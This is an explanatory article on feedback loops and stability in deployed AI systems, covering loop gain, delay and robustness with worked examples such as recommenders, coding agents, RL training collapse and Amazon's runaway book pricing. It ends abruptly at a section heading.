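# Stability and error amplification when AI outputs feed back through humans, tools and markets

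## How the output of a deployed AI system becomes its input

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Many AI systems end up in such loops once people start using them. A video recommender influences what people watch, and its developers then train it on viewing records. A coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, changes a file and later reads it again. A trading program moves the price that it will read before its next trade. An error in any of these outputs can return to the system smaller, unchanged or larger. The vocabulary for telling these cases apart comes from control theory, which engineers developed for machines such as steam engines, amplifiers and aircraft.

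### Open and closed loops

A home boiler on a timer might run from six to eight every morning, however warm the rooms already are. This is an open loop, because the boiler's effect on the house doesn't influence the timer. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the boiler on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer, so the heat the boiler gives out affects whether it is running half an hour later. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines a closed loop more generally as two or more systems that influence one another in a cycle, and an open loop as one in which something breaks that cycle.

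A system's environment is everything outside it that its outputs act on and its inputs come from. For the thermostat, that means the boiler, the air, the walls and the weather. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which applies control theory to AI, divides the environment into the part a system is meant to act on, which control engineers call the plant, and the wider surroundings, which can influence the system without being its target. In the house, the boiler and the rooms are the plant, and the weather belongs to the wider surroundings. The distinction is useful because AI outputs often change things that nobody meant to steer. For example, the operator of a recommender may only want the next click, but the recommendations may also shift people's tastes.

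The state of a loop is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve. In the house, these are roughly the air temperature, the wall temperature and whether the boiler is on. A disturbance is an influence from outside the loop that pushes the state off course, such as someone opening a window.

Feedback also has a sign, which is negative if the feedback opposes a deviation and positive if it reinforces one. A thermostat provides negative feedback when it turns on the boiler after an open window cools the room. A wrongly wired thermostat that heated a room that was already too warm would provide positive feedback. The terms don't describe whether the results are good or bad, although Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found that writers on machine learning sometimes call a loop "negative"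 simply because its results are bad. The sign also doesn't determine whether a loop is stable, meaning that small disturbances stay small or die out. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against equating negative feedback with stability, since a correction that comes too late or is too strong can itself destabilize the system. Pagan and colleagues point out that a positive loop can settle down if the system contains a limit. Stability depends heavily on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small error.

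A recommender has all the same parts. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained recommender makes suggestions, the suggestions influence the users' next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. The environment is the users and whatever else is happening in their lives. The state includes the users' current tastes, the log of past clicks and the model's parameters. An example of a disturbance is a film winning a prize, which leads many people to search for it for a week.

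The sign of the feedback is harder to determine here than in the house example, because the same software can produce either one. Suppose the recommender overestimates how much someone likes cooking videos. If that person clicks on them because the page offers little else, the logged clicks support the overestimate and the feedback is positive. If the person gets bored and scrolls past, the logged behavior leads to a lower estimate and the feedback is negative.

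People also disagree about what counts as a closed loop. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, observes that connecting two open-loop systems can create a closed one, and that a language model whose parameters never change can still be in a closed loop if it keeps a memory of earlier work. One reply objected that the term should apply only when the system receives an evaluation of its output against some goal, so a chatbot rereading its own text would not qualify. That narrower meaning fits thermostats well, but this section uses the wider one because errors can circulate through loops that nobody designed and that have no goal.

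### Four ways back

An AI system's output can return to it through people, tools, files, prices, or later training data. This can take from less than a second to several years.

When output returns through people, the system produces a suggestion, score or answer, someone acts on it, and the system later takes in a record of the action, such as a click, a repayment or a police report. The delay varies from minutes to years. A navigation service that sends drivers down a side street can measure the resulting traffic within minutes. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing that repeats daily, in which officers go to the districts with the highest predicted crime and the crimes they discover there feed the next prediction. A lender may wait years to learn whether it judged a loan correctly. For large online platforms, outsiders don't know the delay because, as the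 same paper notes, researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

**Tools and files.** Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until it has finished the task. Test results, error messages and file contents usually come back within seconds or minutes. Files can also carry output into later sessions. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises developers to keep their code clean because Claude follows the patterns it finds there, so a clumsy pattern from one session can reappear in code Claude writes months later.

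Eslami and Yu (2026) model this path mathematically in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They treat the agent's memory as part of the state, alongside the physical quantities the agent controls. They write a tool's output as z(t) = T(I(t − τ)), where I is the information the agent had and τ is the tool's delay. A result that arrives now is therefore based on information from τ ago, and the situation may have changed since.

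An AI system's output can return to it as input through prices. When a trading program buys a share, its purchase pushes up the price, which becomes part of the program's next input. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives stock forecasts that influence trading as an example of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. This feedback can take a fraction of a second on an electronic exchange, but with software that recommends rents, it takes until the next lease. In both cases, the program receives a single price that mixes its own effect with everyone else's.

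**Training data.** People publish model-generated text, images and code, which developers collect and use to train later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Developers filter what they collect, so the share that reaches training data differs from the share on the web. Output can take months or years to return as training data, and the model trained on it may belong to another company, in which case the loop runs through the industry as a whole.

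These paths join up. A recommender's output returns through people and then through retraining, and the slower of the two steps sets the pace.

### Where the output re-enters

Pagan and colleagues instead sort loops by which part of the decision process a decision later changes. The process begins when someone from a population comes up for a decision. The decision-maker can see that person's real attributes, such as the ability to repay a loan, only through measured features, such as a credit score. A model trained on past features and outcomes makes a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision, such as lending if the predicted chance of repayment is above a threshold. The decision can then affect five parts of this process, which gives five types of loop.

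To show the differences, the researchers simulated a recommender with 1,000 invented users in two groups and switched on one type of loop at a time.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | People whose accent a speech recogniser handles badly stop using it | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
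| Individual | The person's real attributes | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Interests moved to the extremes |
| Feature | The measurement of the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people who got loans | Predictions became accurate quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
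| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions ended about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

These results come from models and depend heavily on their assumptions. For instance, interests moved to the extremes because, by assumption, every recommendation in the simulation strengthened a user's interest and every omission weakened it. The feature loop deserves as much attention as the alarming rows because it started with a systematic error against one group, and repeated feedback removed that error.

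Pagan and colleagues also describe an adversarial form of some loops, in which people respond strategically to the decision rule. A borrower who opens several credit lines to raise a credit score, without becoming any better at repaying, creates an adversarial feature loop. A student who works harder to meet a college's published criteria creates an adversarial individual loop, so the label need not imply bad intent. The researchers checked the five types against 27 papers, many of them on algorithmic fairness. The scheme best suits decisions about individual people, and it fits awkwardly when a coding agent rereads its own files, because that loop involves no such decision.

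Two feedback loops of the same type can have opposite effects, with one helping to make a prediction come true and the other helping to prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange extra follow-up, and the patient stays well. A naive accuracy check would count the second prediction as a mistake, even though it helped the patient.

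### Errors and changes that are not feedback

Many failures involve no feedback loop. For example, a program that reads invoices might misread a blurred figure, causing a company to pay the wrong amount. The mistake may be expensive, but it doesn't affect how the program reads the next invoice. Even a hundred such mistakes from the same faulty scanner are not feedback, because none of them causes another.

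A cascade is closer to a loop, because its errors do cause further errors. A speech recogniser mishears the name of a drug, a summarising program copies it into a patient's notes, and a booking program sends the patient to the wrong clinic. Pagan and colleagues call this a series connection, where each system's output is the next system's input. It is still an open loop, so the harm can grow at every link but stops growing where the chain ends. If the hospital later trains the speech recogniser on those same notes, the chain becomes a closed loop and the error can pass through it again.

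Drift is the hardest to separate from feedback. The data a system receives may change for reasons unrelated to the system. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, and contrast it with a triage system that alters which patients arrive at the hospital. A change counts as drift if it would have happened with the system switched off.

A system that is retrained on new data does not necessarily feed its output back into its input. Pagan and colleagues note that if new cases enter the training data regardless of what the system decided about them, and its decisions do not feed back anywhere else, the system is an open loop with a memory. For example, a weather model may be retrained every night on new observations, but its forecasts do not change the weather. Retraining is the natural response to drift that comes from outside the system, but if the system itself causes the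 drift, the retrained model changes the data again.

Both kinds of drift usually occur together, and separating them requires a comparison group that the system does not influence. Such groups are hard to get. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes that it is difficult to prevent interaction between users who receive the recommendations and users who do not.

### Why a test on fixed data misses the loop

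The usual way to test a model is to run it on recorded inputs and compare its outputs with known answers. The inputs are fixed beforehand, so the outputs cannot change them, and the test cannot show how feedback would affect an error.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a test on recordings scores a self-driving system in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that its own driving led to. Suppose the system steers 20 centimetres too far to the right. In the recording, the next frame shows the car in the middle of the lane, because the human driver was there. In a closed-loop simulator, the car is still 20 centimetres off and the system has to recover.

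Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from tests on recorded drives and tests in a closed-loop simulator. Among seven systems, the one that stayed closest to the recorded human path had the second-lowest driving score in the simulator, 37.72. The system with the highest score, 65.89, was only average at matching the human path. A more careful test on recordings predicted the simulator results much better. It checks a planned four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. It ranked eight systems in almost the same order as the simulator did (a rank correlation of 0.90). Tests on fixed data can therefore predict closed-loop performance well, at least for systems similar to those for which someone has already compared the two. Even then,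 one very cautious system came third on the recordings and fifth in the simulator, which penalises driving too slowly.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) reports a large gap between a network's accuracy on recorded data and its performance in a feedback loop. Lippi trained a small neural network to help control a simulated exoskeleton joint. Its mean squared error on the recorded data was 0.0001, but when the network was frozen and run in the loop, 64 of 100 simulated runs diverged. The deployed network also had to follow much larger movements than any in its training data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the harder task from that of the loop. A version that used feedback to keep learning in small, limited steps while it ran followed the target far more closely than the frozen network did in its stable runs.

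A test can reveal loop behaviour only if the system's earlier actions can affect its later inputs, which is how *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) defines interactive evaluation. Such a test is practical for a coding agent, whose loop takes minutes. For a recommender or a lending model, one pass through the loop may take longer than any trial before release, which leaves simulation beforehand and measurement afterwards. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* calls for that measurement at every retraining, because a single measurement cannot show whether an effect is growing or shrinking.

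## Loop gain and stability: when an error dies out and when it grows

Much of the theory of stability grows out of one line of arithmetic. Let e(n) be the error after n trips round a loop. Then

e(n+1) = g · e(n) + d(n)

where g is the loop gain and d(n) is the disturbance, the new error that enters from outside during that trip. Suppose a recommender overestimates someone's liking for cooking videos by 10 points. If 60% of the overestimate survives each round of clicks and retraining, g is 0.6 and the error runs 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2. If the clicks inflate it by a tenth each time, g is 1.1 and the error reaches 26 points after ten rounds.

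Most loops have several links, and the loop gain is the product of their gains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems* gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the amplifier multiplies the sound by 20 and one twenty-fifth of that returns to the microphone, the loop gain is 0.8 and an echo fades. If the amplifier is turned up to 30, the loop gain is 1.2 and the echo grows into a howl.

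| Gain g | What is left of a one-off error of 1 after 10 rounds | Where a constant disturbance of 1 per round leads | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.001 | 0.67 | halves every round, changing sign |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | halves every round |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | halves in 6.6 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 100 | halves in 69 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | grows by 1 each round | no decay |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | no limit | doubles in 70 rounds |
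| 1.1 | 2.59 | no limit | doubles in 7.3 rounds |

### From damping to runaway

With a gain g between 0 and 1, a one-off error fades, but a disturbance that recurs every round accumulates. The loop carries the newest disturbance in full, plus g times the one before, plus g² times the one before that, and so on. These add up to 1/(1−g) times the disturbance, which is 2 times at a gain of 0.5, 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. A small persistent bias can therefore become a large one even in a loop that is stable by every definition below.

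A gain just below 1 also makes the error slow to build up. At 0.99 the error takes 69 rounds to get halfway to its final value, which is nearly six years for a model retrained monthly. With a disturbance of 1 each round, the error after ten rounds is 9.6 at a gain of 0.99 and 10.5 at a gain of 1.01. Ten rounds of noisy data would hardly be enough to distinguish the two loops, even though the error in the first levels off at 100 and the error in the second keeps growing.

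Random disturbances do less damage than constant ones because they partly cancel. If each round adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the total error settles at 1/√(1−g²), which is 2.3 at a gain of g = 0.9 and 7.1 at g = 0.99. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for systems that repeatedly revise their own knowledge, such as a language model reworking its answers. If the revision rule stays the same and every revision shrinks the expected error but adds some noise, the error falls towards a floor set by the noise, after which more rounds bring almost no improvement.

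At a gain of exactly 1, an error stays the same size from round to round. This happens when an agent keeps a running total and never checks it against the receipts. A single $5 error stays in the total permanently, and a $5 error every month adds up to $60 in a year. Random errors also accumulate, but their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

When the gain g is above 1, the error keeps growing. It doubles every ln 2 / ln g rounds, so halving the initial error delays the growth by only one doubling time. The formula 1/(1−g) still gives a number, but it is misleading. At a gain of 1.5 and a disturbance of 1, it gives −2. This is a fixed point (1.5 × −2 + 1 = −2), but an error that starts anywhere else moves away from it.

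A negative gain means that the correction overshoots. At a gain of −0.5, an error of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, then −1.25. At −1.5, the error also changes sign each time, but it grows. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes language-model agents that estimate numerical answers while a separate program suggests corrected values. If the program removes a fraction α of the current error and the agents follow it exactly, the gain is 1−α, so the loop is stable for any α between 0 and 2. At α = 1.5, the correction is 50% too large, and the error still dies out. The paper retracts a claim that the loop was stable only with weak correction and little delay, but the stable range of α does shrink sharply when the correction arrives late.

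Correction can also make a stable loop worse. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies forecasting models that take their own forecasts as input, and analyses an idealised correction that adds the current error back at each step. With one variable, this changes the multiplier from a to a−1. The correction stabilises a loop with a multiplier of 1.2 by reducing it to 0.2, but it changes a multiplier of 0.1 to −0.9, so errors that would have died out quickly die out slowly. The paper presents its stability condition as a design principle, not a guarantee for the full forecasting system.

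### What "stable" means

"Stable" has different meanings in different fields. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that some machine-learning researchers call a model stable if shifts in the data don't affect it. Control engineers use the word to describe how a system behaves over time, and they have several definitions of it.

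A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if errors that start small enough stay small. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any error that starts below δ stays below ε forever. These errors need not shrink, but if they also go to zero, the fixed point is asymptotically stable.

A system can be unstable even if its errors eventually shrink to zero. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in which every path except one ends at the same point on a circle, but a path that starts just past that point travels all the way round before it arrives. The point is unstable because even a tiny initial error on that side grows large before it dies out.

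Exponential stability also requires the error to shrink at some minimum rate. There must be constants C and r, with r below 1, such that the error after n rounds is at most C · rⁿ times the initial error. In the one-line loop, C is 1 and r is the size of g. Nonlinear loops, in which the gain depends on the size of the error, can converge without meeting this condition. In the loop e(n+1) = e(n) − e(n)³, for example, an error of 0.1 takes about 150 rounds to halve and about 600 more to halve again.

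The definitions so far concern an error with no new disturbances. Bounded-input bounded-output stability concerns disturbances that keep coming. LibreTexts' *BIBO Stability of Discrete Time Systems* defines it as any bounded input yielding a bounded output. For the one-line loop, the worst-case error is 1/(1−|g|) times the largest disturbance. The absolute value matters when the gain is negative. At a gain of −0.9, a constant disturbance ends up multiplied by only 0.53, but one that switches sign every round ends up multiplied by 10, because each new disturbance pushes in the same direction as the overshoot.

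Engineers need both kinds of definition because a system can meet one and fail the other. The running total that nobody checks is Lyapunov stable, since the error from a single slip stays the same size, but it fails the bounded-input test, since the error from a slip repeated at every step grows without limit. A trial that introduced only one slip would miss this. Dahleh and colleagues describe a system that passes the bounded-input test but is not Lyapunov stable. Its output is the difference between two quantities that grow together, so the output stays bounded while both quantities grow without limit.

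Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function to prove stability without following every possible path. This is a quantity, like energy, that is zero at the fixed point and positive around it, and that never increases as the system moves. For the one-line loop without disturbances, e² is a Lyapunov function whenever g is between −1 and 1, since each round multiplies it by g².

Nobody has a general method of this sort for loops that contain language models. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model sets goals for a faster conventional controller, such as one in a robot or a power grid. They call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem and propose treating the model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the conventional loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the mistakes are bounded, the whole system's deviation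 stays within a limit that depends on how large the mistakes are and how long the model waits between decisions. The weak point is the condition that the mistakes are bounded. Du and Chan assume only that large mistakes are improbable, and they allow that such mistakes may be more likely than a normal distribution would imply. They offer the argument as a design template, not a theorem.

### Several variables at once

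Real loops carry several errors that affect one another. In the same recursion, e then becomes a list of errors and g becomes a matrix A, a table of the gains from each error to itself and to the others. The loop is asymptotically stable if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a particular mixture of errors without changing its proportions.

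Suppose a recommender's error about a user's tastes distorts the tastes themselves, and that distortion feeds back into the error. Each round, the error and the distortion both keep half of their own value and gain 0.6 times the other's. Either one alone would halve every round. But if both start at 1, both reach 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 after one round, and they keep growing by 10% a round because 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the system. If the cross-effect falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the larger eigenvalue drops to 0.9 and the errors die out. Testing the parts separately would miss the instability because it comes from the coupling.

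*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) uses the same condition in a mathematical model in which distortions spread from an AI system through a population and back again. In the long run, one pattern of distortion outweighs all the others, and the loop amplifies distortion when the largest eigenvalue of the model's matrix exceeds 1. Applying the model to a real network would first require estimating that matrix.

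For systems that change continuously and not in rounds, the condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

### Why runaway growth stops

No error can grow by a fixed percentage forever. Often the growth ends in saturation, when the error reaches a limit such as a budget, a price cap or the end of a scale. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.5 but nothing in it can exceed 100. An error of 1 reaches that ceiling in 12 rounds and stays there. A slightly smaller input at the ceiling still produces 100, so the gain there is effectively zero and the loop is stable, although it is unstable near zero.

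Growth can also end in a permanent oscillation. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Behavior* analyses an electronic oscillator whose resting point is unstable. Any small disturbance grows, but the amplification weakens as the oscillation gets larger, and the motion settles into a cycle of fixed size, called a limit cycle.

So a calculation of gain near a fixed point applies to small errors. Dahleh and colleagues explain how much it proves. If all the eigenvalues of the approximation near the point meet the stability condition with room to spare, the point is stable, but perhaps only for small disturbances. If any of them clearly breaks the condition, the point is unstable, though the calculation doesn't show where the system will go instead. If an eigenvalue is borderline, the calculation may not show whether the point is stable.

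The restriction to small disturbances can matter a lot. Consider e(n+1) = 0.5 · e(n) + 0.05 · e(n)². Near zero the gain is 0.5, and an error of 8 shrinks to 7.2, then 6.2, and eventually toward zero. An error of 12 grows to 13.2 and keeps growing. The boundary is at 10, and no experiment with small errors would find it. Beyond such a boundary, the doubling time can also shrink. *Dynamic Behavior* includes the equation dx/dt = x², in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and x becomes infinite in finite time. No physical system does that, but the example shows that a constant doubling time is an assumption.

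### The $23.7 million book about flies

A well-documented small example of a runaway loop comes from Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a member of his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but one of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, cost $2,198,177.95.

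Eisen worked out the rules by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The gain per round is the product of the two factors, 1.2684, so the prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled every 2.9 days.

The figures fit this account closely. Ten rounds starting from $2,198,177.95 give $23,698,697, about $41 more than bordeebook's peak price of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Nobody recorded the start of the spiral. From an ordinary price of about $135, the same rules would take about 41 rounds to reach the price that Eisen's laboratory first saw and 51 to reach the peak. If the spiral began near that price, it probably ran for about six weeks before anyone remarked on it.

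Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to have the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would require a markup. But neither rule depended on the book's cost or on whether anyone was buying it, so nothing pulled the price back. If profnath had averaged its calculated price with a fixed $40, the gain would have been 0.63 and its price would have settled at about $55.

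On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. This reset changed the state of the loop but not bordeebook's rule. Four days later the price was back up to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011). The old factors would have produced $171, $217 and then $275, so something else had probably changed too. By April 26 profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

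Eisen noted that the sellers' software had no built-in sanity check, but sellers today can get one. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that Aura, a company that sells repricing software, recommends strict minimum and maximum prices. A $200 maximum would have stopped bordeebook two rounds after the reset, but it would have left the book at $200, because a cap limits an error without correcting it.

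Aura's warning is about falling prices. Repricer.com, another vendor the paper quotes, calls beating competitors by one cent a common strategy. If two sellers both do this, the loop has a gain of exactly 1 and a constant disturbance of minus two cents a round, which takes a $20 book down to $10 in 500 rounds. If they undercut each other by 1% instead, the gain is 0.98, so the loop is exponentially stable and the price converges to zero.

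### Stable loops that do harm

None of the definitions of stability requires the fixed point to be desirable. A pendulum with friction is stable when it hangs straight down and unstable when it balances upright, but an engineer controlling a rocket wants to keep it upright. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommends asking whether a loop converges to a desirable state.

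A recommender can settle on a wrong estimate in this way. If its page layout adds 10 points to the estimate of someone's interest in cooking at every retraining, and the gain is 0.5, the estimate settles 20 points too high. Successive measurements then agree, so a developer who monitors only for change will think the system is healthy. The same monitoring would also miss a loop that accurately tracks the wrong target.

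A gain below 1 doesn't mean the harm is small. If a lender's scoring error costs borrowers $1 million in the first round and the gain is 0.9, the losses add up to $10 million by the time the error has died out. Harm can also be serious with no feedback at all, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database.

When a loop's gain is close to 1, a small error in measuring it also makes a large difference to the predicted amplification. Suppose researchers measure a loop's gain as 0.97, give or take 0.02. The loop could then multiply a constant disturbance by anything from 20 to 100.

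In a stable loop with several variables, an error can grow a great deal before it shrinks. Suppose two errors each halve every round, but the second also adds ten times its value to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the loop is stable. If the second error starts at 1 and the first at 0, the first jumps to 10, stays there for another round, and then begins to fall. A system that breaks when the first error reaches 8 would break in the first round.

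## Delay and robustness: how slow or how wrong a correction may be

A correction that works when it is prompt can make an error grow when it is late. In the earlier example, a recommender overestimates someone's liking for cooking videos by 10 points. Suppose that at every retraining its developers subtract the error measured in their latest user survey. If the survey is current, one round removes the error. If the survey is one round old, the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating. If it is two rounds old, the error runs 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40, and the swings keep growing. With either delay, the developers keep subtracting an error they have already removed.

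The general rule behind these numbers is

e(n+1) = e(n) − k · e(n−d)

where k is the fraction of the measured error that each step subtracts and d is the age of the measurement in steps. The delay adds variables to the loop, because its future now depends on the last d+1 errors and not just the latest one. The eigenvalue test for loops with several variables therefore applies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, a paper on training neural networks, used it to derive the exact limit: k must be above zero and below 2 sin(π/(4d+2)).

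| Delay d (steps) | k must stay below | Limit on k times d | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.24 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.285 | 1.42 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.149 | 1.49 | 42 steps |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 1.56 | 402 steps |

For long delays, the upper limit on the product of k and d approaches π/2, or about 1.57. The same limit applies to a correction that acts continuously, de/dt = −k · e(t−τ), where k is a rate and τ is the delay. This correction is stable if kτ is positive and below π/2. If measurements arrive two hours late, k must stay below 0.79 per hour. At the limit, the error oscillates with a period of four times the delay, so the correction lags by a quarter of a cycle.

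Errors die out fastest when k is well below the limit. With no delay, k = 1 removes an error in one step. With a delay of one step, the best k is 0.25, and the error roughly halves with each step. With a delay of two steps, the best k is about 0.15, and the error eventually shrinks by about a third per step.

*Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (Bartha, Garab and Krisztin, 2012) analyses a model of animal populations with the same limits. The population's growth rate falls as crowding rises, and a parameter sets how strongly. The equilibrium is stable for parameter values up to 2 if growth responds to current crowding, and up to 1 if it responds to the previous generation's. The paper proves that, with the one-generation delay, a population that recovers from small disturbances also recovers from large ones. This isn't true of every delayed loop, and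 the paper cites a counterexample in a related equation with a delay of at least three steps.

Delay is a bigger problem when the error grows by itself. Suppose the error would grow at rate a without correction, so that de/dt = a · e(t) − k · e(t−τ). If the delay τ is longer than 1/a (1.44 doubling times), no value of k stabilises the loop. An error that doubles every hour therefore needs a correction based on measurements less than 87 minutes old. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) observes that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve systems that diverge too fast for people to control manually. Some arguments about AI catastrophe also assume that humans intervene slowly.

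### Stale data in the training of neural networks

Training a neural network is a long series of corrections. Each step estimates how the error depends on the network's weights, then changes the weights in proportion to a setting called the learning rate. Engineers often let a step use an estimate based on older weights to keep all their processors busy. Yang and colleagues show that in the simplest case this gives exactly the equation above, with k equal to the learning rate times the curvature of the error. At a delay of ten steps, training is stable only if k is below 0.149, and their simulation with k = 0.2 diverged. Their system reduces the learning rate for longer delays and adds a second correction. It produced models of similar quality to those trained without older weights, and used up to 2.7 times less memory or had up to 4.3 times higher utilisation.

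*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines delay in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Two small Llama language models were trained on mathematics problems, each learning from answers generated by a copy of itself that was refreshed only every S updates. Whether training collapsed depended on S times the learning rate. In the main experiment, every run was stable when this product was 1.6 millionths or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 millionths or more. At a learning rate of 0.2 millionths, for example, training was stable when the copy was refreshed every 8 updates, but collapsed after 160 updates when it was refreshed every 16.

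This resembles the limit on k times d, but Song and colleagues propose a different mechanism. In their model, stale answers push the weights further in the direction they are already moving, which is positive feedback rather than a late correction that overshoots. They also found that lowering the learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. With S at 32, cutting the rate from 1 millionth to 0.1 millionths moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At 0.08 millionths, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A long period of improvement is therefore weak evidence that a loop is stable.

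*GAC* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning became less stable as its data got staler. But *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) reports that short delays can be harmless in language model pretraining. One formula meant to compensate for the delay had almost no effect at normal strength and made training worse at higher strength.

### Margins and the small-gain theorem

Engineers use margins to describe how close a loop is to instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the loop became unstable, and the delay margin is the extra delay the loop could tolerate. For the rule above with a delay of one step, the limit on k is 1, so a loop with k = 0.4 has a gain margin of 2.5. That loop would still be stable with a delay of three steps but not four, so its delay margin is two steps.

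Robustness is stability under a stated amount of error in the model of the environment. The amount matters because a loop can remain stable under either of two errors alone but become unstable when they occur together. In the same example, if users react twice as strongly as the developers assumed, the effective k rises to 0.8 and the loop remains stable. It also remains stable if the only error is that the survey arrives one step later than planned. If both happen, the later survey lowers the limit to 0.618, which is below the k of 0.8, so the error grows.

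The small-gain theorem can guarantee stability with much less knowledge of the loop. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) lists it first among its practical conditions for stability. A system's gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all possible inputs. A loop of two systems, each stable alone, is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Suppose a pricing model passes on at most half of any error in its market data, and the market multiplies errors in the model's prices by at most 1.6. The product is 0.8, so the loop is stable and multiplies an error entering the market data by at most 1/(1−0.8), or 5.

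A pure delay changes when a signal arrives but not its size, so its gain is 1 and the guarantee holds however late the signals are. For example, if an error would halve by itself each round, a correction with k below 0.5 can't destabilise it at any delay. The delays in the opening example were dangerous because the recommender's error didn't fade by itself.

The theorem also applies when the engineers' model has an unknown error. They treat the difference between the model and reality as a second system in the loop. If that difference never exceeds 20% of the signal passing through it, the loop is stable as long as the rest of the loop multiplies signals by less than 5. Because the theorem doesn't account for the sign of the feedback, it fails to certify many stable loops.

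### Bode's trade-off

Even a robust feedback loop can't suppress every disturbance. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode found that reducing a loop's errors at some frequencies must increase them at others.

Suppose the recommender's survey is one round old, and that without correction the error would swing up and down as fashions change. With k = 0.25, the correction shrinks a 60-round swing to 41% of its uncorrected size but enlarges a 7-round swing to 139%. If the developers double k to 0.5, the slow swing falls to 21% and the fast one rises to 219%. The fast swing grows because the error has often changed direction by the time the correction arrives.

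To state this exactly, let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. For a stable loop whose parts are also stable, and whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

over all frequencies from zero upwards. Because of the logarithm, halving errors across one range of frequencies costs as much as doubling them across another range of the same width. *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) relates that Stein called this a "conservation of sensitivity dirt". If the system would be unstable without feedback, the total is positive, so the amplification must outweigh the suppression.

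Feedback is still worthwhile because disturbances are stronger at some frequencies than at others. A designer can accept amplification where disturbances are weak, or spread it thinly over a wide range of frequencies. The theorem applies to linear loops with fixed rules, so it doesn't give exact figures for a language-model agent that changes its own methods as it works.

### Cruise control in a line of cars

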